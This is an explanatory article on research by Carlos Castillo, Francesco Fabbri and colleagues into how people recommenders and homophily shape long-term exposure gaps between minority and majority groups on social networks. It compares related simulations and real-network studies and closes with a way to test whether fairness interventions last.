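# Carlos Castillo's work on long-term exposure inequality in people recommender systems

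## Exposure in people recommender systems and the one-round study of 2020

A people recommender is an algorithm that suggests accounts to follow or connect with on a social network. Examples include Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow". Most people recommenders use existing links to make suggestions. If many of the accounts a user follows also follow a certain person, that person is a good candidate to suggest. Accepting a suggestion adds a link to the network, and the recommender computes its next suggestions from the updated network.

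A suggestion saves the user who receives it some searching and gives the person it points to a chance of gaining a follower, and followers bring attention. Suggestions can affect more than popularity, since job and education sites also use people recommenders, as Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) note in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*. Castillo, who co-wrote that paper, had already made the broader point about search engines in *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking*, the 2018 write-up of a keynote talk. He wrote that researchers had traditionally judged a search engine by how well it serves the person searching, but that the results were increasingly people too, and their place in the ranking could affect their careers or social lives.

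*Exposure Inequality*, which appeared at the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) in 2022, has four authors. Francesco Fabbri, the first author, was then a doctoral student at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Maria Luisa Croci was at Sapienza University of Rome, and Francesco Bonchi worked at both the ISI Foundation in Turin and Eurecat, a technology centre in Barcelona. Carlos Castillo (they/them) holds a research professorship at Pompeu Fabra from ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies. Castillo came to algorithmic fairness from information retrieval, the study of search engines, after some years at Yahoo and at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Castillo and Bonchi co-advised Fabbri's thesis, *Algorithmic Bias in Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, which Fabbri defended in October 2022. Castillo contributed to this line of work as a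 supervisor and co-author. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, a list of their publications by theme, they credit Fabbri with leading the papers on link recommenders.

On ICREA's website, Castillo describes their aim in fair search and recommendation as "seeking to give similar items similar exposure". The phrase also appears in ICREA's 2022 profile, *Carlos Castillo*, but not in a later profile, *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, which instead mentions risk-assessment tools and datasets for machine learning. The aim corresponds to one of the conditions Castillo set for a fair ranking in 2018, that similar items be treated consistently. Another condition is that disadvantaged groups have a sufficient presence in the results. The first condition concerns individuals and the second concerns groups, and a recommender can do well on one and badly on the other.

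### Exposure, homophily and in-degree

Exposure here means the share of all recommendations in a round that point to members of a group. The 2020 study calls this visibility. The exposure gap is the difference between a group's exposure and its share of the users. Both papers divide users into two groups by an attribute such as age or gender, and call the smaller group the minority and the larger one the majority. These terms refer only to size, so men are the minority where women outnumber them.

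In an example network of ten users, three are in the minority and seven in the majority, and everyone follows two others, making twenty links. Minority members send six of these links, four of them to other minority members. Majority members send the other fourteen, four of them to the minority. A user's in-degree is the number of links pointing to them, which here is their number of followers. Eight links point to the three minority members, so their average in-degree is 2.7, against 1.7 for the majority.

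Homophily is the tendency to link to one's own kind. Fabbri and colleagues measure it as the fraction of a group's outgoing links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of the users:

h = (links that stay inside) / (all links the group sends) − s

Here s is the group's share of the population. A positive h means that the group is homophilic, zero that it is neutral, and a negative h that it is heterophilic. In the example the minority has h = 4/6 − 0.3 = 0.37 and the majority h = 10/14 − 0.7 = 0.01. Subtracting s corrects for group size. A larger fraction of links stays inside the majority (71%) than inside the minority (67%), but a group that makes up 70% of the users would keep about 70% of its links inside the group if it linked at random.

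Suppose a recommender makes one suggestion to each of the ten users, and five of the ten suggestions are minority members. The minority's exposure is 50% and its population share is 30%, so the exposure gap is 20 percentage points.

This measure is fairly crude. It counts every suggestion equally, while the measure of exposure that Castillo sets out for search results weights each position in the list by the attention it tends to draw. It also compares exposure with the number of people in each group, while the fairness rule in that paper, which comes from Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, compares exposure with how relevant a group's members are to the searcher. Treating any exposure gap as unfair therefore assumes that the two groups merit equal attention per person. Exposure also doesn't determine what people gain from it. *The Impact of Ranking Interventions and Task-Level Factors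 in Recruitment Interfaces* (Castillo, 2025) reports from user studies of recruitment that groups can have balanced visibility in a ranked list of candidates and still end up with unbalanced shortlists.

### The glass ceiling study of 2018

A theory of how homophily and recommenders together could hold a group back existed before Castillo's group took up the idea. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, studied about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. They collected the data in 2014, before Instagram suggested accounts, so the network came from organic growth, meaning links that people form without a recommendation. According to Columbia University's account of the study, *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), men were 1.2 times more likely to like or comment on men's photos than on women's,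 while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1.

The researchers then computed whom two common recommenders would suggest on this network: Adamic-Adar, which scores a pair of users by the neighbours they share, and a two-step random walk, which lands on friends of friends. Martineau reports a figure of 48% for women at a threshold of ten connections in the original data. At ten recommendations, it was 36% under Adamic-Adar and 30% under the random walk. She seems to describe these as percentages of all women, but the figure for men in the original data is 52%, which brings the total to 100%, so they are most likely the shares of women and men among the users who pass the threshold. The drop was steeper among the most popular accounts, and the researchers call this a glass ceiling.

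The mathematical half of the paper explains how this can happen, and The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains the model. Users join one at a time, and each is red with probability r, which is less than one half, and otherwise blue. A newcomer either picks an existing user at random or copies a link from one. Copying favours users who already have many links, which is a rich-get-richer effect. The link always forms if the chosen user has the newcomer's colour, and otherwise forms with probability ρ. In the version with a recommender, some newcomers find their contact by a two-step random walk instead. Stoica and her co-authors proved that the red users' share of links settles below r under organic growth and lower still with the recommender, which therefore enlarges a bias the network already had.

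These theorems describe a stylised network, and Fabbri and colleagues object that they need strong assumptions, namely that one group already has the advantage in in-degree and that the recommender is of the random-walk type. The model also assumes that both groups are equally reluctant to link to each other, which was not true on Instagram, where the larger group lost out. Whether a minority gains or loses seemed to depend on how homophilic each group is, so testing this required networks in which homophily varies.

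### One round of recommendations

That was the subject of the first ICWSM paper, *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (2020), which Fabbri, Bonchi and Castillo wrote with Ludovico Boratto of Eurecat. They took real social networks, divided the users into a minority and a majority by attributes such as gender or age, and ran existing people recommenders for a single round. Their data included a sample of 500,000 users and about 2.8 million links from Tuenti, once known as "the Spanish Facebook". A link meant that one user had posted on another's wall. When they split the users at age 16, the minority made up 30% of the sample. They also built synthetic networks in which they could set the size of the minority and the homophily.

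On the real networks, Fabbri and colleagues found signs that homophily within the two groups largely determines which group a recommender favours, and by how much. Real networks differ in many ways at once, so this evidence was only suggestive, and the team tested the idea on synthetic networks. Homophily played a key role there too, and could raise or lower a group's exposure depending on the recommender and the make-up of the network.

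Why should homophily help one group and hurt the other? Recommenders work from the links that exist, so it is worth knowing which group those links already favour. A short derivation, which is not part of the 2020 study, gives the direction. Write s_m and s_M for the two groups' shares of the users, and h_m and h_M for their homophily, with the small m for the minority. Assume that both groups send equally many links per person. Minority members then send a fraction s_m of all links, and by the definition of homophily a fraction s_m + h_m of those stay in the minority. Majority members send the remaining s_M, of which s_M + h_M stay in the majority, so that s_m − h_M cross over to the minority. The minority's share of all incoming links is therefore

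s_m × (s_m + h_m) + s_M × (s_m − h_M) = s_m + (s_m × h_m − s_M × h_M)

The part in brackets is the minority's starting advantage, the amount by which its share of incoming links exceeds its share of the population before any recommender has run. In the ten-user example it is 0.3 × 0.37 − 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.10, which matches the minority's 40% of the links and 30% of the people. Each product is the surplus of links that a group keeps to itself, and the group with the larger surplus receives more than its share of links. A neutral minority has no surplus, so it starts with less than its share if the majority is even mildly homophilic.

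In the Tuenti sample, Fabbri and colleagues put the minority's homophily at 0.42, which means that 72% of its links stayed inside the group, although the group made up only 30% of users. Its surplus is 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.126. The majority was somewhat homophilic as well, but the minority starts ahead unless the majority's homophily is at least 0.18, the value at which the two surpluses are equal. The formula gives only the starting position, and the algorithm determines how much of the advantage remains in the recommendations or how far it grows. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same number of links, which may not be true in a real network.

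The formula also helps explain the 2018 results. It gives more weight to the majority's homophily, so a minority can be more homophilic and still start behind. A minority that makes up 30% of the users must be more than 2.3 times as homophilic as the majority to start ahead. Suppose that everyone turns down half of their potential links to the other group, much as in the model of Stoica and colleagues but without the copying. Homophily is then 0.16 for a minority of 30% and 0.12 for the majority, and the minority starts 3.8 points behind. On Instagram the minority was men. If the ratios of 1.2 and 1.1 measure preference after allowing for how many men and women there were to choose from, men's homophily was about 0.05 and women's about 0.02. That gives men a small advantage of a little under one point, in the direction that the Columbia researchers found.

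A group's exposure is a total, so it doesn't show how the recommendations are spread among the group's members. In the ten-user example, all five suggestions that point to the minority could point to the same person, and the minority's exposure would still be 50%. According to a later summary by Fabbri and colleagues, the 2020 study showed that homophilic networks can amplify the rich-get-richer effect. A minority can therefore gain exposure as a group while most of its members gain none, which would fall short of Castillo's aim of similar exposure for similar items.

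The 2020 results cover a single batch of suggestions on a fixed network. Users in the study don't accept or reject the suggestions, so no in-degree changes and there is no second round to be affected. Fabbri and colleagues later called this the main limitation of their earlier work because it missed the long-term effects.

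## How the long-term simulation is set up and run

Fabbri and colleagues simulated the feedback loop for 20 rounds to study effects beyond the first. In each round, a recommender learns from the current network and suggests accounts to a sample of users, who accept one suggestion each on average. The new links are added to the network before the next round. The simulation let the researchers change the homophily, the group sizes or the algorithm separately, which would be hard on a live platform.

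### The five networks

Fabbri and colleagues start the simulation from the Tuenti sample of the 2020 study, which they call G0 and again split at age 16. Its 500,000 users have 2,813,744 links, or about 5.6 each. *Gender homophily in online dyadic and triadic relationships* (Laniado, Volkovich and colleagues, 2016) reports that Tuenti's terms excluded anyone under 14. The younger group therefore spans only about two years of age.

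G0 has a realistic structure but only one level of homophily and one minority size. To vary both, the researchers altered the real network rather than building new ones. They first changed the size of the minority by picking users at random and flipping their group label. For G1, they moved 100,000 of the 150,000 minority members to the majority. They then changed the homophily by rewiring links, so that a link to someone in one group pointed to someone in the other instead. Rewiring keeps each user's number of outgoing links the same but moves a follower from one person to another.

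The aim was to make as few changes as possible, but some networks needed many. Lowering the minority's homophily from 0.42 to −0.25 for G3 meant redirecting 67% of its links, while raising it to 0.6 for G4 meant redirecting only 18%.

| Network | Minority's share of users | Minority homophily | Majority homophily | Minority's starting share of incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | 30% | 0.42 | somewhat positive | – |
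| G1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 14% |
| G2 | 45% | 0.5 | 0 | 67.5% |
| G3 | 30% | −0.25 | 0 | 22.5% |
| G4 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 34% |

The last column comes from the starting-advantage formula, which for G4 gives 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. Before any recommender has run, the minority is therefore ahead in G1, G2 and G4 and behind in G3.

G1 and G2 both have a homophilic minority, which is small in G1 and nearly half of the users in G2. G3 is the only network of the five with a heterophilic minority. G4 is polarised, with 90% of each group's links staying inside the group. The minority's homophily is similar in G1 and G2, but its share of links received initially exceeds its share of users by 4 percentage points in G1 and 22.5 in G2. As a ratio, its share of links is 1.4 times its share of users in G1 and 1.5 times in G2. Comparing exposure gaps in percentage points would therefore make G2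 look far more unequal than G1 from the outset.

### How the recommenders choose

Each recommender ranks candidates for a user and suggests the top three. A candidate must be a friend of a friend (someone two links away whom the user doesn't yet follow) whom the recommender hasn't suggested to that user before.

Looking only two links away greatly reduces the number of candidates. Among 500,000 users there are about 250 billion possible links, but a user with 5.6 contacts who have 5.6 contacts each has only about 30 candidates. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, cite an experiment on IBM's SocialBlue network in which friend-of-friend suggestions had the highest acceptance rate of the algorithms tested, though the resulting links saw the least activity.

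Adamic-Adar gives less weight to shared contacts who have many links, on the assumption that sharing a little-known contact is better evidence of a connection than sharing a celebrity. In the standard formula, a contact with d links has a weight of 1/log(d), so one with 10 links counts three times as much as one with 1,000. Fabbri and colleagues use a version for directed links, since one user can follow another without being followed back.

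SALSA, the method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow", uses a random walk that moves along a link to an account, then back to another of that account's followers, and so on. A candidate's score is the probability that a walk from the user ends up at that candidate. The walk often reaches accounts with many followers because many links lead to them.

Alternating least squares (ALS) is a form of collaborative filtering, which many film recommenders use. It treats a link as a sign of interest, as a film service treats a viewing. Every user gets two short lists of numbers, one describing them as a follower and the other as someone to follow. The algorithm adjusts one set of lists while holding the other fixed, then swaps, until multiplying the lists together roughly reproduces the existing links. A high product for a link that doesn't exist yet means the candidate probably appeals to people with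 tastes like the user's.

The random baseline picks candidates with equal probability. It is a useful comparison because it has no scoring rule, but it isn't neutral between the groups, since the existing links determine who is a candidate. In G1, half of the minority's links and a tenth of the majority's go to the minority. A path of two links ends at a minority member with probability 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 16%, compared with 10% for a random pick from all users. The 16% is only a rough guide to the baseline's exposure, because several paths can lead to the same candidate. Popular accounts also have an advantage, because they are two links away from more people.

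### How users respond, and how fast the network grows

Fabbri and colleagues tried several models of how people choose from the list to see whether this affects the results. The two extremes are the "lazy" model, in which the user always accepts the first of the three suggestions, and the random model, in which the user is equally likely to accept any of them, regardless of the recommender's order.

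The position-biased model lies in between, and the researchers used it for most of their experiments. It reflects people's tendency, familiar from search engines, to choose results near the top of a list. The suggestion in position i gets a weight of 1/log(i + 1), and its probability of being chosen is that weight divided by the sum of the weights. With base-2 logarithms, the three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so the probabilities are about 47%, 30% and 23%.

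A fourth, mixed model accounts for differences between users. In every round, each user picks one of the other three models at random and follows it. Averaging the three gives about 60% for the first suggestion, 21% for the second and 19% for the third.

In each round the researchers sample 20% of the users at random, to represent the people who are online. These 100,000 users get three suggestions each, or 300,000 in total. Since they accept one suggestion on average, the network gains about 100,000 links per round. Over 20 rounds it gains about 2 million, which is 71% of the original number. The average user is sampled four times and goes from 5.6 outgoing links to 9.6, and only about 1% of users are never sampled. A round has no fixed length in real time, so this growth is a better measure of "long-term" than the number of rounds.

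Users reject the other 200,000 or so suggestions in each round. The recommender never repeats a rejected suggestion to the same user, so it has to move down its ranking for that user. A platform that keeps repeating its best suggestions might concentrate exposure more than the simulation does.

### Organic growth

In the simulation, links form only if the recommender suggested them, so nothing else can change the network and cause and effect are clear. On a real platform, people also find each other without recommendations, and those links might dilute the recommender's effect or add to it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate from LinkedIn's engineering team that recommendations account for over half of all links. Even at that rate, nearly 2 million other links could form on a real platform alongside the 2 million that the simulation adds.

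Zhang and colleagues built a simulation to separate the two. It starts with 100 users in two equal groups, and five more join at every step. A newcomer first links to some strangers, preferring similar ones, and then to some of those strangers' contacts. In runs with a recommender, existing users also receive suggestions and accept half of them. One recommender picks friends of friends at random, like the baseline in the 2022 paper, and another favours users with similar characteristics.

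Zhang and colleagues ran the same model with and without a recommender and took the difference as the recommender's total effect. Part of that effect is indirect. Suppose Ana follows a suggestion to connect with Ben, and a newcomer who meets Ana then befriends Ben through her. The recommender didn't suggest that last link, but the link might not exist without it. To measure such effects, the researchers added a third run in which newcomers can't use recommended links to find people. They found that indirect effects could be substantial and that they persisted after the recommendations stopped.

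Their main result is that short-term and long-term effects can have opposite signs. The friend-of-friend recommender made the number of links per user more equal while it was running than it would have been under organic growth. After it stopped, inequality rose above the organic-growth level, because existing users had already built up many links and people who joined later had far fewer. The 2022 simulation can't produce this effect, because nobody joins its network.

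Zhang and colleagues also show that comparing a network only with its own past can be misleading. They measured clustering, which is how often a user's contacts are connected to each other. For the friend-of-friend recommender, the before-and-after comparison roughly doubled the apparent effect. For the similarity-based recommender, it gave the wrong sign, because clustering was already falling under organic growth and the recommender only slowed the fall. A before-and-after comparison is safe in the 2022 simulation, where the network would not otherwise change, but the size of the change may not carry over to a real platform.

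In one of their experiments, with a homophilic minority of 40% and a heterophilic majority, the friend-of-friend recommender helped the majority more, although the minority would seem to have the advantage. Majority members were already linked to most of the minority members near them, so the recommender had mainly other majority members left to suggest to them. This is more likely in a small, dense network like theirs, which has about 2,000 users by the end, than in the Tuenti sample.

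Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, approach the problem statistically. They treat contacts between users as events in time and split the rate of each kind of contact into two parts. The baseline is the rate at which people would make such contacts anyway. The rest is reinforcement, since each contact makes further contacts of the same kind more likely for a while. The model is a Hawkes process, a standard tool for events that trigger more events. In its simplest form the long-run rate is

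rate = μ / (1 − α)

Here μ is the baseline rate and α is the average number of further contacts that each contact directly triggers, which must be below one. Suppose contacts within groups and between groups have the same baseline, but α is 0.5 within groups and 0.2 between them. The rates are then 2μ and 1.25μ, so 62% of contacts are within groups, compared with 50% from the baseline alone.

Perez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 300 users in three groups. They estimated the baseline from a period before the recommender started, and the reinforcement from the period after. One recommender was a graph convolutional network, a neural network that learns from the links around each user. The current rates implied that 75% of contacts were within groups when they trained it once, and 80% when they retrained it partway through. Retraining seems to strengthen the feedback,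 so the effects in the 2022 simulation, where the recommender retrains in every round, may be stronger than on a platform that updates its model less often.

The method separates baseline from reinforcement, but this only roughly separates organic growth from recommendations. People also make new contacts through old ones without an algorithm, and the model would count those contacts as reinforcement. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is more direct, but it depends on their model of how people meet. Neither study measures how an exposure gap in the Tuenti network would develop with organic growth included.

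### Other simplifications

Users in the 2022 simulation never remove a link, so in-degree can only rise and nobody loses an early lead in followers. This probably makes inequality look more durable than it is. Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which users who accept a suggestion also drop an existing link at random, and the delayed effect on inequality shrank.

The acceptance models also don't account for who the suggested person is. If people prefer suggested contacts from their own group, both groups become more homophilic as the network grows, as happened when Zhang and colleagues let acceptance depend on similarity. An equal rise in homophily in both groups favours the majority under the starting-advantage formula, because the majority is larger. The simulation could therefore overstate a minority's gains, unless the minority has the stronger preference for its own group. Fabbri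 and colleagues acknowledged the omission and planned to study it.

The model has only two groups, so everyone outside the minority counts as part of one majority, even if that majority contains several smaller groups that fare differently. It also can't represent someone who belongs to two minorities. The paper reports exposure for the network as a whole and notes that analyzing separate communities might be more revealing.

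The random labels affect only G1 and G2, since the minority makes up 30% of users in the other networks. In G1, two thirds of the original minority are relabeled as majority but keep their old links. If 72% of the minority's links were within the group before relabeling, only about 24% are afterward, and homophily falls to 0.14. Rewiring raises it back to 0.4 but doesn't recreate the close-knit circles of friends that a real minority of that size might have. Adamic-Adar relies on shared contacts, so it could treat a real minority quite differently.

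Finally, the links in the Tuenti data are wall posts. According to Laniado and colleagues, friendships on Tuenti were mutual, and the data on wall messages cover only three months, from September to December 2010. Two friends who didn't write to each other in those months have no link in the simulation, so the recommender may suggest them to each other even though they are already friends. Homophily can also differ between friendships and wall messages. The same study found that the gap between women's and men's preference for their own gender was particularly marked in wall messages, where women were strongly homophilic and men hardly at all. A network of friendships or follows could therefore give a minority a different starting position, even with the same users.

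## How exposure gaps grew, and whether the results hold elsewhere

Over the 20 rounds, the minority's exposure rose in networks where the minority was homophilic and fell slightly where it was heterophilic. Fabbri and colleagues found the rise in G1, G2 and G4, even though the majority in G4 is also homophilic. The original Tuenti network, G0, behaved almost exactly like G4. G3 was the only network in which the minority's exposure was below its share of users.

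Exposure changed at different speeds under different recommenders. In the networks with a homophilic minority, it started at similar values under ALS and SALSA. Under ALS, exposure rose quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off, while under SALSA it was still rising at round 20. A one-round test like the 2020 study would have found similar exposure under both, and even 20 rounds don't show how large the gap under SALSA would eventually become. Adamic-Adar and the random baseline had much weaker effects.

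A gap can be large even if it changes little. The two-link calculation that put the minority's exposure under the random baseline at about 16% in G1 gives about 79% in G2, 24% in G3 and 37% in G4. These are rough figures for the first round. The minority makes up 45% of users in G2, so its exposure would exceed its share of users by about 34 percentage points before any feedback, even though the random baseline has no scoring rule.

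The calculation also suggests why the heterophilic minority lost so little. In G3 only 5% of the minority's links stay inside the group, but the majority is neutral and sends 30% of its links to the minority. Most two-link paths pass through the majority, so the minority's exposure doesn't fall far below its population share of 30%.

On G0, Fabbri and colleagues found similar trends under all the acceptance models, which describe how users choose from the list. This is plausible because users only pick among three suggestions from the same recommender. If all three are from the same group, the choice can't affect that group's gains. The researchers concluded that the acceptance model matters less than the recommender and the starting network. On G1, they also tried longer lists, which made little difference, and smaller samples of users, which slowed the growth because each round added fewer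 links.

### Speed and magnitude

According to the abstract, the minority's homophily affects how fast the gap grows, and the minority's size affects how large the gap is. The evidence comes from nine further networks, all with a neutral majority. The minority makes up 10%, 30% or 45% of the users and keeps 5%, 50% or 95% of its links inside the group. For each network, a heatmap shows the minority's exposure in every round relative to the first.

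The preprint gives two opposite accounts of what drives the effect's speed and severity. According to the paragraph describing the heatmaps, the fraction of links inside the minority affects only the severity, and the minority's size affects only the speed. Observation 3, which comes next, attributes speed to homophily and severity mostly to size. The abstract that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2022 agrees with Observation 3, and *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) repeats that version in its review of earlier work.

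The test's design makes it hard to tell which account is right. Homophily is corrected for group size, so it changes when the group's size changes and the fraction of links inside the group stays fixed. If half of a minority's links are inside the group, its homophily is 0.4 when it makes up 10% of the network and 0.05 when it makes up 45%.

Measuring growth relative to the first round also favours small minorities. Exposure can't exceed 100%, so a minority that starts at 79% can grow by a factor of at most 1.3, while one that starts at 16% can grow by a factor of 6. Fabbri and colleagues found the strongest relative growth in G0, G1 and G4, where the minority is 30% of the users or less. This fits the abstract, but the ceiling could explain some of the difference. It is safer to conclude only that homophily and minority size both affect how the gap develops than to attribute its speed to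 one and its magnitude to the other.

### Concentration on a few users

To measure inequality within each group, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and near 1 when one person has them all. With N users in order from the fewest followers (y₁) to the most (y_N), it is

G = (1/N) × [N + 1 − 2 × (N × y₁ + (N − 1) × y₂ + … + 1 × y_N) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)]

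Suppose four users have 1, 1, 2 and 6 followers. The weighted sum is 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 17 and the total is 10, so G = (5 − 3.4)/4 = 0.40. If the most popular user gains two followers, the counts become 1, 1, 2 and 8, and G rises to 0.46. If the two least popular users gain one follower each instead, G falls to 0.25. G stays the same if users gain followers in proportion to the number they already have.

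In the simulation, the Gini coefficient of in-degree rose in both groups in every network, quickly under ALS and SALSA and far more slowly under Adamic-Adar and the random baseline. Inequality grew even in groups that weren't homophilic. In G3, it grew more within the neutral majority than within the heterophilic minority.

Exposure became concentrated on very few people. In G1, the 1% of the minority with the most followers, 500 people out of 50,000, had over 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. On average, each appeared in about 300 times as many suggestions as the other members. For those other members to get an average amount each, the minority would need about 40% of all exposure, four times its share of the users. In G3, the recommendations to the majority's members went only to its top 3% after 15 rounds, leaving out about 340,000 people. Adamic-Adar didn't produce the same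 increase in concentration, but 20% of users consistently had 75% of the exposure.

According to the abstract, the rich-get-richer effect occurs in both groups "independently of their level of homophily". This claim is broader than what was tested, because none of the five main networks has two neutral groups. Observation 5 covers only minorities that are homophilic or heterophilic. Two of the nine heatmap networks are nearly neutral, with minority homophily of 0.05 and −0.05, but the paper reports only exposure for them, not the Gini coefficient.

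Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, compared networks with and without homophily. They scored users by PageRank, a measure of importance in which a link from an important account counts for more. When users linked to others based only on popularity, the Gini coefficient of the scores was about 0.5. When links also depended on homophily, it was between 0.7 and 0.9. These are single snapshots, but they suggest that inequality can arise without homophily and that homophily makes it worse.

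### A simulation in which minorities lost more often

Ferrara and colleagues also simulated repeated recommendations, and minorities lost visibility more often than they gained it. Visibility here means the minority's share of the top 10% of users by PageRank. The simulations ran for 30 rounds on synthetic networks of 1,000 users, who followed about 30 people on average. In each round, every user accepted one suggestion and dropped a random existing link, so someone with 30 links would lose over 60% of the original ones by the end.

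Three of the five recommenders left visibility mostly unchanged, but where it did change, losses were more common than gains. One of the three was a version of Twitter's "Who to Follow", which uses SALSA, so the contrast with the steady rise in the Tuenti networks needs explaining.

Relative homophily explains part of this. Ferrara's team set homophily on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The three recommenders strengthened the majority when both groups were at 0.8, but could strengthen the minority when it was at 0.9 and the majority was at 0.7. The starting-advantage formula gives the same reversal. If we ignore the effect of popularity in these networks, a 30% minority starts about 4 points behind in the first case and 5 points ahead in the second. In G4, the minority starts 4 points ahead. None of the networks from G1 to G4 has a homophilic minority that starts behind, so the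 finding that a sufficiently homophilic minority gains may not hold when the majority is also strongly homophilic.

Similarly, Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that the majority's homophily in their snapshots was about twice as important as the minority's in predicting whether the minority had its fair share of top positions. The 2022 simulation varies the majority's homophily very little, since the majority is neutral in all but G0 and G4.

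The three recommenders reduced minorities' visibility especially sharply when both groups were heterophilic, a combination not found in the Tuenti networks. When the majority is heterophilic, a minority often starts with more than its share of top positions. Losing some visibility could then bring it closer to its share of the population, so a loss in this study doesn't necessarily widen the gap.

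Exposure can also rise while visibility stays the same, if new attention goes to minority members who are already among the 100 people in the top 10%. Ferrara and colleagues found networks in which links within the minority increased while its visibility fell. They also found no consistent effect of group size. Larger minorities generally lost less than smaller ones when the majority was heterophilic, but under the same three recommenders, they lost more when both groups were homophilic.

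The studies largely agree about inequality between individuals. Four of the five recommenders raised the Gini coefficient of in-degree, and Node2Vec lowered it. Node2Vec represents users as points in space, placing those with similar surroundings in the network close together, and suggests the nearest ones. A user can be near another without having many followers. But Node2Vec could suggest people from anywhere in the network, and it might reduce inequality less if it had to choose among friends of friends. The study also assumed that all five recommenders were equally relevant to users, so it doesn't show whether the greater equality would make suggestions less relevant.

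Collaborative filtering doesn't always concentrate attention either. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated feeds of posts for 1,000 users over 60 days. Ranking by popularity concentrated visibility on a few posts, while collaborative filtering spread it widely. This may differ from the ALS result because posts left the feed after 72 hours, so none could build on an early lead for long, whereas accounts in the 2022 simulation never lose followers.

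### Evidence from real networks

Cao, Helic and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, found that fairness improved in three real networks. They used emails at the energy company Enron, shared board memberships in Norway and joint papers in computer science, with women as the minority in each. The researchers trained recommenders on successive snapshots of each network to test how changes in the network affected the recommendations. Nobody received these recommendations, so the study did not test the feedback loop in the 2022 simulation, where recommendations change the network.

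The improvement also depends on the measure. The main one treats an equal split between the groups as fair, whatever their sizes. Suppose women's share of the users grows from 20% to 25% and their exposure grows with it. The difference between men's and women's exposure falls from 60 to 50 points, although the exposure gap is zero throughout. Women's share did grow in all three networks. Cao and colleagues also used a measure that adjusts for group size. For a minority with population share s and exposure E, it is

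|s × (1 − E) − (1 − s) × E| = |s − E|

The researchers calculated the size of the exposure gap separately for each user's list and then averaged the results. By this measure, fairness didn't improve in the Enron and Norwegian networks and became slightly worse in the third network.

Evidence from live platforms is stronger for the rich-get-richer effect. A 2016 study of Twitter by Su, Sharma and Goel, which Ferrara and colleagues cite, found that the most popular users gained far more than average from "Who to Follow".

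More recent evidence comes from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. In June 2024 it introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can create and others can follow with one click. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) traced about 20% of all follows on the platform to these packs by the end of 2024, although only 6% of its 25 million users were in one. Members gained 39% more new followers after one week, and 85% more after four, than accounts outside the packs with similar followings and activity.

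Accounts that ended up in many Bluesky starter packs were already more popular before the feature existed, and their lead widened afterwards. Some of that widening might have happened anyway, since Bluesky grew about tenfold that year. The study supports the general pattern but doesn't test a people recommender, because users rather than an algorithm choose the members of a pack. It also doesn't compare demographic groups, so it doesn't show whether minorities gain or lose exposure.

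The Bluesky data help in judging what the simulations assume about how often users remove links. About 94% of the follows from starter packs were still in place at the end of 2024. Over those six months, users behaved more like those in the 2022 simulation, who never remove a link, than like those in Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, who drop one for every link they add.

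## How to test whether a fairness intervention lasts

Fabbri and colleagues conclude that designers of people recommenders should account for existing biases and try to limit long-term gaps in exposure. They expect a trade-off, because suggestions that keep a gap small over many rounds may be less relevant to the people who receive them. They note that platforms could use the simulation to test a new algorithm before deploying it. But they didn't test any intervention, and none of the four recommenders they compared has a fairness rule.

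A researcher can test whether a fairness intervention lasts by running the same feedback loop in two simulations that start from the same network, with the fairness rule added to only one. The researcher then compares the two simulations after many rounds.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first has to decide whether recommendations, new links or total followers should be equal. Exposure parity, a common choice, requires the recommender to suggest members of each group in proportion to the group's size, but this doesn't guarantee each group a proportional share of new links. Suppose every list of three suggestions has a minority member in third place. The minority gets 33% of the exposure but only 23% of the new links under the position-biased acceptance model. Giving more weight to higher positions solves this problem, but people may still accept suggested members of one group more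 readily.

Giving everyone the same number of new links leaves the absolute gap between groups unchanged. If majority members average 34 followers and minority members average 26, and everyone gains ten, the difference is still eight. The majority's lead falls from 31% to 22%, but minority members would have to gain more followers per person than majority members to close the gap.

The next step is to find out which group is behind, since it isn't always the minority. In G2, the minority starts well ahead, so a rule that always boosts the minority would widen the gap, while exposure parity would reduce the minority's exposure. In G3, the minority starts behind, so the same boost could help.

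The recommender then has to apply the rule in every round, because the feedback loop keeps running after a one-off correction. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a rule that also checks who is behind each time. Before ranking the candidates, it adds a bonus to the score of everyone in a group that has fallen short of its target:

bonus = g × max(0, target so far − exposure so far)

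Here g sets the strength of the correction. If a group should have received 7,000 recommendations by now and has received 5,000, the bonus is 2,000 × g. If it has received 8,000, the bonus is zero.

Finally, the researcher has to track outcomes within groups as well as between them. Under exposure parity, G1's minority would get 10% of the 300,000 suggestions in each round, or 30,000. If the top 1% of the minority still got 75% of these, those 500 people would average 45 suggestions each. The other 49,500 would share 7,500, or about one for every seven people, even though the exposure gap between the groups would be zero.

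The 2022 simulation would need some changes to test whether an intervention lasts. Its users accept one suggestion on average, no matter who is on the list, and all of them are equally likely to be online. New links therefore follow exposure closely, apart from the effect of position on the list, and exposure parity would probably look more effective than it is on a real platform.

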